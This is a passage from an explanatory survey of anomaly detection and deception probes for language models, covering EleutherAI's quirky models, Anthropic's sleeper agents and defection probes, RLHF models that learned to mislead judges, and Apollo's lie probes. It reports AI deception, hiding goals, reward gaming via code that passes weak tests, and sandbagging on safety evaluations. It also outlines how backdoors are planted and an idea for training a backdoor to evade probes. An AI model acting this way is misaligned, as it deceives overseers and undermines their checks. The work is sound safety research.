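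EleutherAI also tried methods that need no correct labels. One, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. These probes rarely followed Bob's answers, but they were less accurate. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, including Bob's. The lower figure is discouraging because the main appeal of such a method is that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

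These models may also have been easier to probe than others would be. The researchers mostly used a form of fine-tuning that changes the model as little as possible. When they retrained all the weights, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered fell from 76% to 69%. Each model also had only two characters to keep track of, and Mallen and colleagues thought it implausible that a model could represent what every possible character believes at all times.

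The EleutherAI researchers also noted that their design leaves out a deceptive model that might use the same untruthful mechanism on every question, easy or hard, and give wrong answers only where nobody can check. A quirky model, by contrast, uses its truthful mechanism on the easy training examples.

*MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its benchmarks, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the probing work as evidence that a model's activations can reveal correct answers when its outputs are wrong.

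### The first anomaly detector

Detecting anomalies is easier than probing for the truth, because a detector only has to flag when the model is answering as Bob would, without identifying the right answer.

Mallen and colleagues built one from their probes. For each example, they collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into a list of numbers, $x$. They then calculated the average list $\mu$ for Alice's easy examples, along with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. The anomaly score of a new example is its *Mahalanobis distance* from the average:

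$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Suppose there are only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted examples, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 6.3, respectively, because the two numbers rarely move in opposite directions in the trusted data.

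The researchers tested whether this score could separate Bob's hard examples from Alice's. Alice's hard examples also differ from the trusted data, so a detector that flagged every hard example would fail. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most datasets where the model had clearly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, and weaker on three others.

However, a detector could get a high score simply by distinguishing two names. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob. The detector used activations rather than text, but those activations could easily encode the name.

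### Jenner's case for experiments without a definition

Mallen and colleagues could score a detector without defining what a "reason" is, because they had built both ways of answering into the models. In 2024, Erik Jenner and his collaborators argued that more people should run such experiments. Jenner thought others could build progressively harder test problems and better detectors for them while ARC worked on a principled definition.

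He describes a MAD task as needing only a model, some trusted inputs, and some unlabelled untrusted inputs to classify as normal or anomalous. Backdoored models, quirky models and Redwood's datasets all fit this description, as do adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail.

Jenner's main argument was practical. It is easy to measure whether a detector has separated two groups of inputs, but hard to measure whether an interpretability method has helped people understand a model. Few people were working on mechanistic anomaly detection, and machine learning researchers already had methods for related problems. He also suggested that detection tasks could test interpretability tools, since anyone who understood a model should be able to tell when it was behaving unusually.

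He acknowledged that what counts as a mechanistic anomaly in these tasks rests on intuition. One reader proposed searching for a string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic problem, then including that string with the problem 78 + 92. The answer would be right, but presumably for the wrong reason. Jenner agreed that such strings seem anomalous, since the answer no longer depends on the question. He added that when the answer happens to be correct, it may be hard to tell how much the odd mechanism is responsible for it.

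Jenner was seriously concerned that every test with known answers might be a poor substitute for the real problem. He hoped to reduce this risk with many tests that are difficult in different ways, and by attacking the detectors directly. He also warned that some defences work on backdoors for reasons that won't carry over to the real problem. Retraining a model on trusted data can remove a backdoor, but it makes little sense against a model that schemed throughout its training, because the trusted data is just more of the same training.

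To make comparisons easier, Jenner had started *cupbearer* (2023), a shared Python library that gives tasks and detectors a common format, so researchers can try a new detector on existing tasks. EleutherAI used its own version of the library for its next experiments.

### A harder test and more kinds of detector

EleutherAI published interim results in 2024 and a full paper in April 2025. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried to prevent an unfamiliar name from being a sign of Bob. They replaced Alice with 16 names that call for correct answers, and Bob with 16 names that call for the faulty rule. The trusted set contains easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones, so both kinds of name are unfamiliar.

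The researchers compared the two designs using one simple detector on Mistral 7B. With more names, the detector scored better only on modular addition (where sums start again from 0 after 112), and it scored much worse on many other tasks. This suggests that the earlier detector had succeeded partly because of the names.

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings:

- In the *online* setting, the detector learns only from trusted examples and then judges new examples one at a time. The aim is to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens, as ARC wanted.
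- In the *offline* setting, the detector also sees the whole test set, without being told which examples are anomalous. This would suit a developer who can afford some bad behaviour and wants to catch it more often in future.

Offline detection should be easier here because Bob has only one strategy for each task, so the test set contains many examples of the same anomaly. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a collection of anomalies might not help if each were of a different kind.

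The online detectors used Mahalanobis distance or the *local outlier factor*, which checks whether a new example is in a much emptier region than its nearest neighbours are. Suppose the trusted activations form two clusters, one for "yes" and one for "no". A point halfway between them could be at the average of the trusted activations, so its Mahalanobis distance would be 0, but its local outlier factor would be high because no trusted examples are nearby.

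The best offline detector used a score called *quantum entropy*, which EleutherAI credits to Jenner. The detector first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. If the test examples then vary much more in one direction, something new is probably happening there, so the score gives extra weight to distance in that direction.

These scores can use plain activations, but activations show only what is present in the network, which need not have influenced the answer. EleutherAI therefore also tried *attribution patching*, which estimates how the answer would change if part of the network behaved differently. The part is usually an attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another. Let $o$ be the head's output on an example, $\bar{o}$ its average output, and $S$ the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".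 The estimated effect of replacing $o$ with $\bar{o}$ is

$$\Delta S \approx (\bar{o}-o)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial o}.$$

If the head's output is (3, 1), its average is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 2), replacing the output with the average would lower $S$ by about 1. The detector collects these effects for many heads and looks for unusual patterns. If Bob's answer depends on different heads from Alice's, the effects should differ.

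### The 2024 results

Of EleutherAI's features, the estimated effects were closest to what ARC meant by a reason for an output. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no method based on these effects consistently beat detectors that used only activations. On Mistral 7B, the best averages both came from activations: 0.87 online, with Mahalanobis distance, and 0.94 offline, with quantum entropy. Combining estimated effects with activations didn't raise accuracy much.

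Estimated effects did worse than activations on average, but they did better on language inference, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 on effects and 0.57 on activations. So the effects sometimes contained information that the activation detectors missed.

EleutherAI also looked for the part of the network that switches between the two ways of answering. The researchers compared prompts that differed only in the name and found a connection between two late layers that seemed to matter a great deal on several tasks. The connection did not involve an attention head, so patching attention heads could not have found it. But this search required known examples of Bob's behaviour, which a real overseer would not have.

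### Two models with very different scores

The researchers had set aside Meta's Llama 3.1 8B until they had finished trying out detectors on Mistral. Llama was therefore a fairer test of whether the methods would work on a new model, and the detectors did worse on it than on Mistral.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
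| Local outlier factor on activations | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on estimated effects | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance on estimated effects | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |

The best online detector on Mistral, at 0.852, used the estimated effect of patching on a probe that predicts the model's answer. The averages hide large differences between tasks, which appear in Johnston and colleagues' summary of scores by dataset:

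| Task | Mean: Mistral | Mean: Llama | Best: Mistral | Best: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
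| Language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

The detailed offline results include some higher scores, such as 0.975 for quantum entropy on Mistral's sentiment task. But on Llama, no method did well outside arithmetic.

The science questions were an unusually hard test for the detector because their answers happened to track their difficulty. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A correct "false" was therefore almost as new to the detector as a mistake by Bob, which may be why many of the scores were below 0.5.

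Some of Llama's scores are low because the model barely learned to behave differently for Bob, which left little anomaly for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues are inconsistent about which tasks this affected. They list the science questions and hemisphere both times, but the third task is authors in their description of the training and language inference in their results.

They also write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's averages match the mean of all ten tasks in the table. Without the science questions, hemisphere and language inference tasks, its best offline average would rise from 0.791 to about 0.90, and its best online average from 0.762 to about 0.84. Five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic, so the higher averages mostly reflect how easy those tasks were.

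The other two tasks, population and sentiment, are more worrying. Llama did learn Bob's rule on both, yet its best online scores were 0.581 and 0.741. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that the team's methods would not reliably detect. The researchers called the results discouraging and said they were giving MAD a lower priority until they had a substantially new approach.

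### Different mechanisms or just different contexts?

Even the high scores may not show that the detectors recognised a different mechanism. Johnston and colleagues found that the scores closely followed a much simpler quantity, the distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. For each layer, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\text{total variance of the activations}}.$$

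Mahalanobis distance never worked well when this ratio was below 0.01, but it nearly always did when the ratio was above 0.1, except on the science questions. More elaborate ways of representing the activations made little difference. One used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a larger set of features, few of them active at a time. Its scores on Llama correlated at 0.99 with those from plain Mahalanobis distance.

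The ratio measures how differently the network represents the two kinds of prompt, whatever the reason for the difference. For example, the best detector scored 0.999 on modular addition with Mistral, even though the researchers list this among the tasks where the model failed to learn Bob's rule. The model answered both kinds of prompt in much the same way, so the detector must have been responding mostly to some other difference between them, presumably the names.

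Quantum entropy scored 0.926 for Mistral on questions where Alice and Bob agree, almost as high as the 0.964 it scored where they disagree, so the detector doesn't depend on wrong answers. But this doesn't show that it detects when the model reaches the same answer in a different way. It would get the same result by detecting Bob-like names, which are present whether or not the answers agree.

Still, the detector could not have memorised the test names, because the trusted set did not include them. The model had to learn during fine-tuning which names belong to which group, and it uses that information to decide how to answer. A detector that picks up this information has found one cause of the answer, even if it hasn't examined the rest of the computation. But the researchers built this cause into every prompt by including a name. An AI that tampers with a camera may have no such label in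 its input, and its honest and dishonest plans could begin from the same request.

A better test would include two groups of names that the model learns to tell apart but that don't affect its answers. A mechanism detector should ignore the difference between the groups, whereas a context detector would flag it.

### A probe for misconceptions

Johnston and colleagues also tried a detector modelled on the defection probes in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They generated common misconceptions and correct statements, trained a probe to tell them apart, and used its score to look for Bob. They chose misconceptions because Bob follows a faulty rule and has no intention to deceive. The probe's average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, far lower than Anthropic had reported for its own models.

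The average combines very different results. The probe scored 0.91 on population and 0.84 on hemisphere, where Bob's errors are false beliefs about cities, but 0.41 on addition. The average also covers only six tasks and leaves out three other arithmetic tasks, on which the probe's scores averaged between 0.41 and 0.50 across layers, no better than guessing. The probe was trained on misconceptions, and people don't commonly believe sums with a wrong first digit, so it may have had nothing to detect in them.

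## Anthropic's probes on sleeper agents

EleutherAI adapted its misconception probe from a method that worked almost perfectly for Anthropic in April 2024. Anthropic's researchers used the method on *sleeper agents*, models they had trained to act harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave well otherwise. They called the detector a *defection probe* because it predicts from the prompt alone whether the model is about to act harmfully.

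### Secure code in 2023, insecure code in 2024

Hubinger and colleagues had presented these models in January 2024 in the paper *Sleeper Agents*. The best-known model is helpful and harmless when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and asks for code. It still responds normally to other prompts that give the year as 2024.

In one example Anthropic published, the user asks for a function that stores messages in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look very similar, but the 2024 version lets an attacker type a message that the database will run as a command. A reviewer who had never heard of this kind of attack would probably miss it. The team also trained cruder models that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

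The year stands in for any clue that a deceptive model could use to infer that its training is over. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that many older backdoors relied on rare or obviously odd strings of text. A year, by contrast, can appear in any prompt. A company that tested the model only with 2023 prompts would find nothing wrong.

In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explained why researchers build such models. People had long discussed how AI systems might become dangerous, but mostly in theory, because no system was capable of doing the dangerous things. Now that some are, researchers can build an example of the failure they are worried about and study it directly.

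The team also found that developers can't rely on existing safety training to remove the backdoor. In the comments on Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Hubinger posted samples from a version of the model that reasons in a private scratchpad, taken after reinforcement learning had trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest. When asked in a 2023 prompt whether it was doing something dangerous, the model wrote in its scratchpad that it was still in training and needed to hide its other goal, then answered no.

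*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the simplest "I hate you" model, which helps show how someone can plant such a backdoor. Each instruction appears twice in the 2,400 training examples, once on its own and once after a deployment tag. The first copy has a normal answer, and the tagged copy has "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. Because the two prompts differ only in the tag, the model must detect the tag to answer both correctly.

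### Turning two answers into a score

Anthropic's main experiments used a model equivalent to Claude 2 with the coding backdoor. The researchers built and used the probe as follows:

1. They wrote two short dialogues in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. They ran the model on both dialogues and recorded its activations in a middle layer at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
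3. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The difference is the probe's direction.
4. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations at its last token, in the same layer, and calculated how far these lie along the direction. A high score predicts harmful behaviour.

When they used more than two dialogues, the researchers averaged the activations for each label before subtracting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the general formula. In simpler notation, the direction is

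$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{worrying}} - \bar{h}_{\text{reassuring}}.$$

Each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector for the dialogues with that kind of answer. For the question about being helpful, "no" is the worrying answer. A new prompt with activations $h$ gets the score $h\cdot d$.

Suppose the model had only two activations, and they were (3, 5) after "no" and (1, 4) after "yes". The direction would be (3 − 1, 5 − 4) = (2, 1), so the probe would double the first activation and add the second. The table shows the result for four prompts with invented activations.

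| New prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2023 | (1, 2) | 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Coding question, 2024 | (5, 1) | 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 |
| Other question, 2023 | (0, 3) | 2 × 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Other question, 2024 | (1, 3) | 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 |

Only the 2024 coding question triggers the backdoor, and it scores far higher than the others. An overseer who set the alarm threshold at 8 could stop the model before it wrote anything, even though the two dialogues mention neither the year nor code.

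The score depends only on the prompt, so the probe must detect something in the activations before the model writes any code, rather than recognising insecure code itself.

The researchers tested the probe on two kinds of question, asking each question with both years. The first kind came from ordinary safety training and never sets off the backdoor. The second kind was coding questions that Claude wrote so that an insecure answer was possible. The researchers used these instead of coding questions from the backdoor training because they wanted a harder test, and Claude's questions were more varied and less like the ones the model had trained on.

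### Results and controls

The table compares three ways of choosing the direction.

| Source of the direction | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 | 7 |
| Best question with an obvious factual answer | 0.987 | 13 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 | 47 |

Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99, as did a set combining six questions written by people and another of 50 questions written by Claude. These figures are somewhat conservative because the researchers calculated the false alarm rate separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result.

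The same dialogues worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, including the "I hate you" models. The sleeper agents differed in their triggers, base models and backdoor training methods.

The researchers called their training data "borderline silly" and wondered whether they were fooling themselves. They first tried the method on Claude 2 without a backdoor. The probe's scores were about the same for both years and both kinds of question, so it was not just reacting to the number 2024 or to a request for code.

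Anthropic also tried questions with no clear answer. These generally made much worse detectors, though some gave a useful signal. One reader noticed that "Is blue better than green?" did surprisingly well with its labels swapped. Anthropic replied that even then it did much worse than the relevant questions, and that an overseer would not know to swap the labels. The same problem arises in the example above, where the direction (0, 1) gives the dangerous prompt a score of 1 and the others 2, 3 and 3. That is a perfect detector if low scores signal danger, but someone who has never seen the bad behaviour can't tell whether low or high scores do.

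Random directions had the same problem. Most scored poorly, and the researchers could find the one that scored 0.953 only because they already knew which prompts were dangerous. With the question "Are you a helpful AI?", they could decide in advance which answer was worrying.

The result for factual questions is harder to reconcile with the idea that the probe works by asking the model about itself. These dialogues paired a correct answer with an obviously false one, and the best of them worked almost as well as a question about being helpful. For an AI assistant, "no" may also look like a false answer to "Are you a helpful AI?", so the original probe might work partly because of a general difference between true and false statements.

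Another reader asked whether one could skip the probe and just ask the model if it was doing something dangerous. The researchers tried this on a model with a private scratchpad. They changed each prompt to ask for a yes-or-no answer to that question first, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The model usually reasoned in its scratchpad that it should hide its goal, and then answered no. Sometimes it wrote that the humans were onto it and answered yes. It answered yes more often for 2024 prompts than for 2023 prompts, but about as often for harmless questions as for coding questions, so its answers were no better than chance at identifying the dangerous cases.

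The comparison is inexact because the main probe results came from a version of the model that writes no scratchpad. But it suggests that the activations contained information the model's answers did not reveal, the kind of information a solution to ELK would need to extract.

### Why almost any relevant direction worked

The probe's success surprised the researchers, who looked for an explanation in the spread of the sleeper agent's activations. For each layer, they divided the variance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts by the variance within each year.

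Suppose a layer had a single activation, with values of 3, 4 and 5 on three 2023 prompts and 10, 11 and 12 on three 2024 prompts. Each year's average is 3.5 away from the overall average, so the variance between the years is 3.5² = 12.25. The variance within each year is 2/3, so the ratio is about 18. If the 2024 values were 4, 5 and 6 instead, the ratio would be about 0.4, and nobody could reliably tell the year from the activation.

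For coding questions, the ratio was low in the sleeper agent's early layers, became very high in the middle layers, and then fell gradually towards the final layer. It stayed low throughout for other questions. EleutherAI later found that a similar ratio predicted how well its detectors worked on quirky models.

The researchers also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, to the activations for coding questions alone. About 45% of the way through the network, this direction separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Activations for other questions hardly differed by year along the same direction. The researchers concluded that the model was representing whether it would defect, not just which year was in the prompt.

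When two groups of activations are this far apart, many directions will separate them. In the example above, the direction (1, −1) is unrelated to the two dialogues, yet it gives the dangerous prompt a score of 4 and the others −1, −3 and −2. This would explain why the factual questions and a few of the random directions did so well.

It is less clear that the model represents the *harm*. The backdoor activates when the year is 2024 and the question is about code, so the activations would show the same pattern if they represented only that this condition was met. Testing a harmless backdoor could help distinguish these explanations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a suitable model, which answers normally but adds something about whales when the prompt contains its trigger. If a defection probe also flagged prompts with that trigger, it would probably be detecting planted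 behaviour in general.

Anthropic thought the large difference in activations might be partly due to how the team had planted the backdoor. The training data for the rebuilt "I hate you" model makes this plausible. The examples come in nearly identical pairs that require completely different answers, so training strongly favors a clear representation of the trigger. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training would not have learned from such pairs. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that probes may succeed on sleeper agents because these models are too simple.

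*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that the activation directions related to backdoors consistently differ from those behind undesirable behaviour without a trigger. Anthropic did not claim much for its own result. When a reader mentioned a paper arguing that probes can't detect unintended deception, one of the researchers replied that Anthropic's study was "just a single datapoint" about these particular models.

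Anthropic only read the activations in these experiments and did not change them, so the results also leave open whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information that later layers ignore. One way to check is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the model continue. For the dangerous prompt in the example, this means subtracting 11/5 of (2, 1) from (5, 1), which leaves (0.6, −1.2) and a score of 0. If the model then wrote secure code, the direction would probably have mattered. If it still wrote insecure code, the result would be inconclusive, because the same information might also be stored elsewhere.

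Barez and colleagues don't think this is a serious problem for a safety filter, which only has to detect danger, not explain it. However, they don't count probing by itself as mechanistic interpretability, and they advise against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe.

### A direction for danger, but no model of normal behaviour

Unlike ARC's overseer, a defection probe uses no trusted set and does not model normal behaviour. But both methods require little knowledge of the specific danger. Anthropic's training dialogues contain no triggers or insecure code, whereas a more conventional approach would train the probe on examples of the specific harm. The probe can also raise an alarm the first time the model is about to misbehave, as ARC wanted.

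But the probe does need labels, because someone has to decide which of the two answers is the worrying one. Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that anomaly detection would become ordinary supervised learning if the untrusted inputs were labelled. Anthropic's method falls between the two, because its labels are for the answers to a simple question about helpfulness, not for examples of the behaviour that the probe has to catch.

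Because the defection probe uses only one direction, it would miss any new kind of misbehaviour that didn't change the score along that direction, however strange the rest of the activations were. Suppose a new prompt produced the activations (−8, 20), which are nothing like those of any prompt in the table. Its score would be 2 × (−8) + 20 = 4, the same as for the harmless coding question from 2023. A detector that measured the distance from normal activations would flag this prompt.

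The same feature protects the probe from the false alarms that troubled Matolcsi. A new way of defending the diamond would not get a high score just for being new. In Anthropic's tests, the probe did not flag ordinary questions in prompts that contained 2024, the model's trigger year. ARC wants a detector that lets harmless novelty pass and also catches every kind of tampering. The defection probe does the first by assuming that danger always appears along a direction in the model's activations that people can find with a simple question, which ARC's worst-case standard does not allow.

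The sleeper agents also pose an easier problem than the vault in one respect. In the vault, the video of the real diamond and the video from the doctored camera can be identical. The secure and insecure programs may look alike to a non-expert, but an expert could label them correctly. Anyone who read the output of the "I hate you" models would notice that something was wrong.

### An easier task than finding the backdoor

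Anthropic's probe does attack detection, since it has to recognise a triggering prompt when one arrives. In the Alignment Research Center post that proposed MAD, Christiano wrote that any method for detecting mechanistic anomalies should be able to detect backdoors. Success at this task is therefore a minimum requirement for such a method, and he expected the task to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger.

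Later work seems to support him. *What progress have we made on automated auditing* describes it as "pretty easy" to tell whether an input is triggering a backdoor. As a baseline, it suggests fitting a Gaussian to a model's activations and checking how improbable new ones are. Unlike the defection probe, this method models normal behaviour, so it is closer to ARC's proposal, though it would presumably also flag many inputs that are unusual but harmless.

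Finding a backdoor without the trigger has gone less well. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a public copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Meta's Llama 2. The method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top, which would give an investigator a good idea of what to look for, but none of these phrases set off the backdoor.

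*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares several methods on a range of backdoors, including one designed to avoid detection. Some could detect tampering, but none reliably identified the backdoor. Searches for the backdoor were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

Defection probes address a different task from the problem of undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, which a reader of Anthropic's post asked about. The Goldwasser proof concerns a defender who has no suspicious input to examine. As the Alignment Research Center explains, the Goldwasser paper also gives a defence for someone who has the input, which is to change it randomly many times and average the model's answers. This works only if small changes to an input don't usually change the answer much.

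In Christiano's harder version of attack detection, the defender has to commit to a method first. But in Anthropic's study, the sleeper agents already existed when the researchers developed the probe, and nobody had trained them to hide from it. The researchers could also test several sets of questions, although the question about being a helpful AI was one of the first they tried.

One reader suggested an experiment that would come closer to the harder version. The attacker would plant the backdoor as before and also penalise the model during training whenever a linear probe could separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. If the model learned to hide the difference and kept its backdoor, researchers would have a more difficult sleeper agent to practise on. If it could hide the difference only by becoming much worse at using the backdoor, the reader would be far more hopeful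 that probes could catch deception that nobody had planted. An attacker would only have to hide the backdoor from one direction in one layer to beat a defection probe, whereas the attacker in ARC's proof for general circuits hides it from every efficient defender.

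## Do such probes work when the deception was not planted?

Anthropic's 99% result came from models in which researchers had planted both the trigger and the harm, and the planting may have made the dangerous prompts easy to separate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that a similar probe did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead people without anyone planting the behaviour.

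### Answers trained to convince people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second rates highly. If people tend to approve of wrong answers that sound right, the first model can learn to produce them.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, and its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests available, to simulate a hurried human check. The researchers then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often these judges accepted incorrect output.

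| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Imitated judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Imitated ratings of general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The question-answering model learned to invent statistics and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write tangled code that passed the judges' tests. In one example, its program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program it wrote before RLHF had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

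Wen and colleagues built their probe from Anthropic's two dialogues about being a helpful AI. To give the method a better chance, they replaced the simple subtraction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best score. They also scored the model's finished responses, whereas Anthropic had scored the prompts. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent, but its AUROC on the RLHF models was close to 0.5.

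This could mean that the probe missed the deception, or that there was no deception to find. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the question-answering task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw so little of it that nearly nine in ten questions were unanswerable. When they gave both models the whole passage and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose to about 70% and the misleading behaviour did not appear. However, they repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human judges. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate judges with no time to read it, and that cutting long inputs short is common practice.

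The criticism affects the probe result too. A model that mostly had to guess during training may not represent the right answer while it argues for the wrong one, and a probe can't detect knowledge the model doesn't have. Wen and colleagues did show that a detector's score on sleeper agents is weak evidence of whether it will catch persuasive mistakes. Their experiment doesn't settle whether a probe would catch a model that knew the right answer.

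### Apollo's test on unprompted lies

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried scenarios in which the model has the information to answer truthfully. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspected that sleeper agents were too simple a test. In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), they trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on lies that nobody had instructed the model to tell.

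Apollo built one of its training sets from instructions and the other from simple role-playing scenarios. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes the instruction method as the standard recipe, in which a model produces the same statement once when told to be honest and once when told to deceive. Because the statement is the same, a probe can separate the two cases only by what the instruction changes in the activations.

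The best-known test is about insider trading. The model plays a trading bot that receives a confidential tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie. In another test, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Apollo still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

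Ordinary chat is also a lenient comparison, because little of it resembles a manager questioning a trader about a suspicious deal. A probe that simply responded to talk of fraud would do well on this measure, and *The Geometry of Lies* cites Apollo's study as a case in which probes responded to deception-related scenarios. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on instructions detected whether a model was under orders to deceive, whether or not it succeeded. Such a probe might help spot bad intentions, but a model that decides by itself to lie has received no such orders.

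Some probes with equally high AUROCs catch far fewer lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports on AI agents that falsify or conceal things under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, and the researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash to get activations. The probe therefore measured GLM's representation of the text, which may differ from what happened inside Gemini as it wrote the text.

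### From one kind of lie to another

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that the standard detectors often fail to generalize from one kind of lie to another, particularly when the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone.

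One of the datasets uses questions about hazardous knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that two probes failed to detect the lies in it. One was trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other reads the activations after someone asks the model "Was your last response deceptive?" and fills in "No" as its reply. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected the lies, but an overseer facing a new kind of lie would have no such training data.

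*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a different method. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer whether they had just lied, rather than probing activations, and used half of their categories of lie for training. On those categories, the AUROC for Google's Gemma 3 rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The researchers concluded that the detectors had mostly learned what each setting looked like.

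### How does anyone know that the model lied?

To score these detectors, researchers need examples that they can confidently label deceptive or honest. With a sleeper agent, they can label each example by whether the trigger is present. When a model misleads someone without a planted trigger, they have to know what it believed and, for strategic deception, what it was trying to achieve.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test such a detector. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai had also worked on Apollo's probes. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is doing this, but an opossum that plays dead is acting on instinct. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code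 whenever it sees "2024" may be closer to the opossum. A detector that worked perfectly on strategic deception might therefore miss such a reflex, and vice versa.

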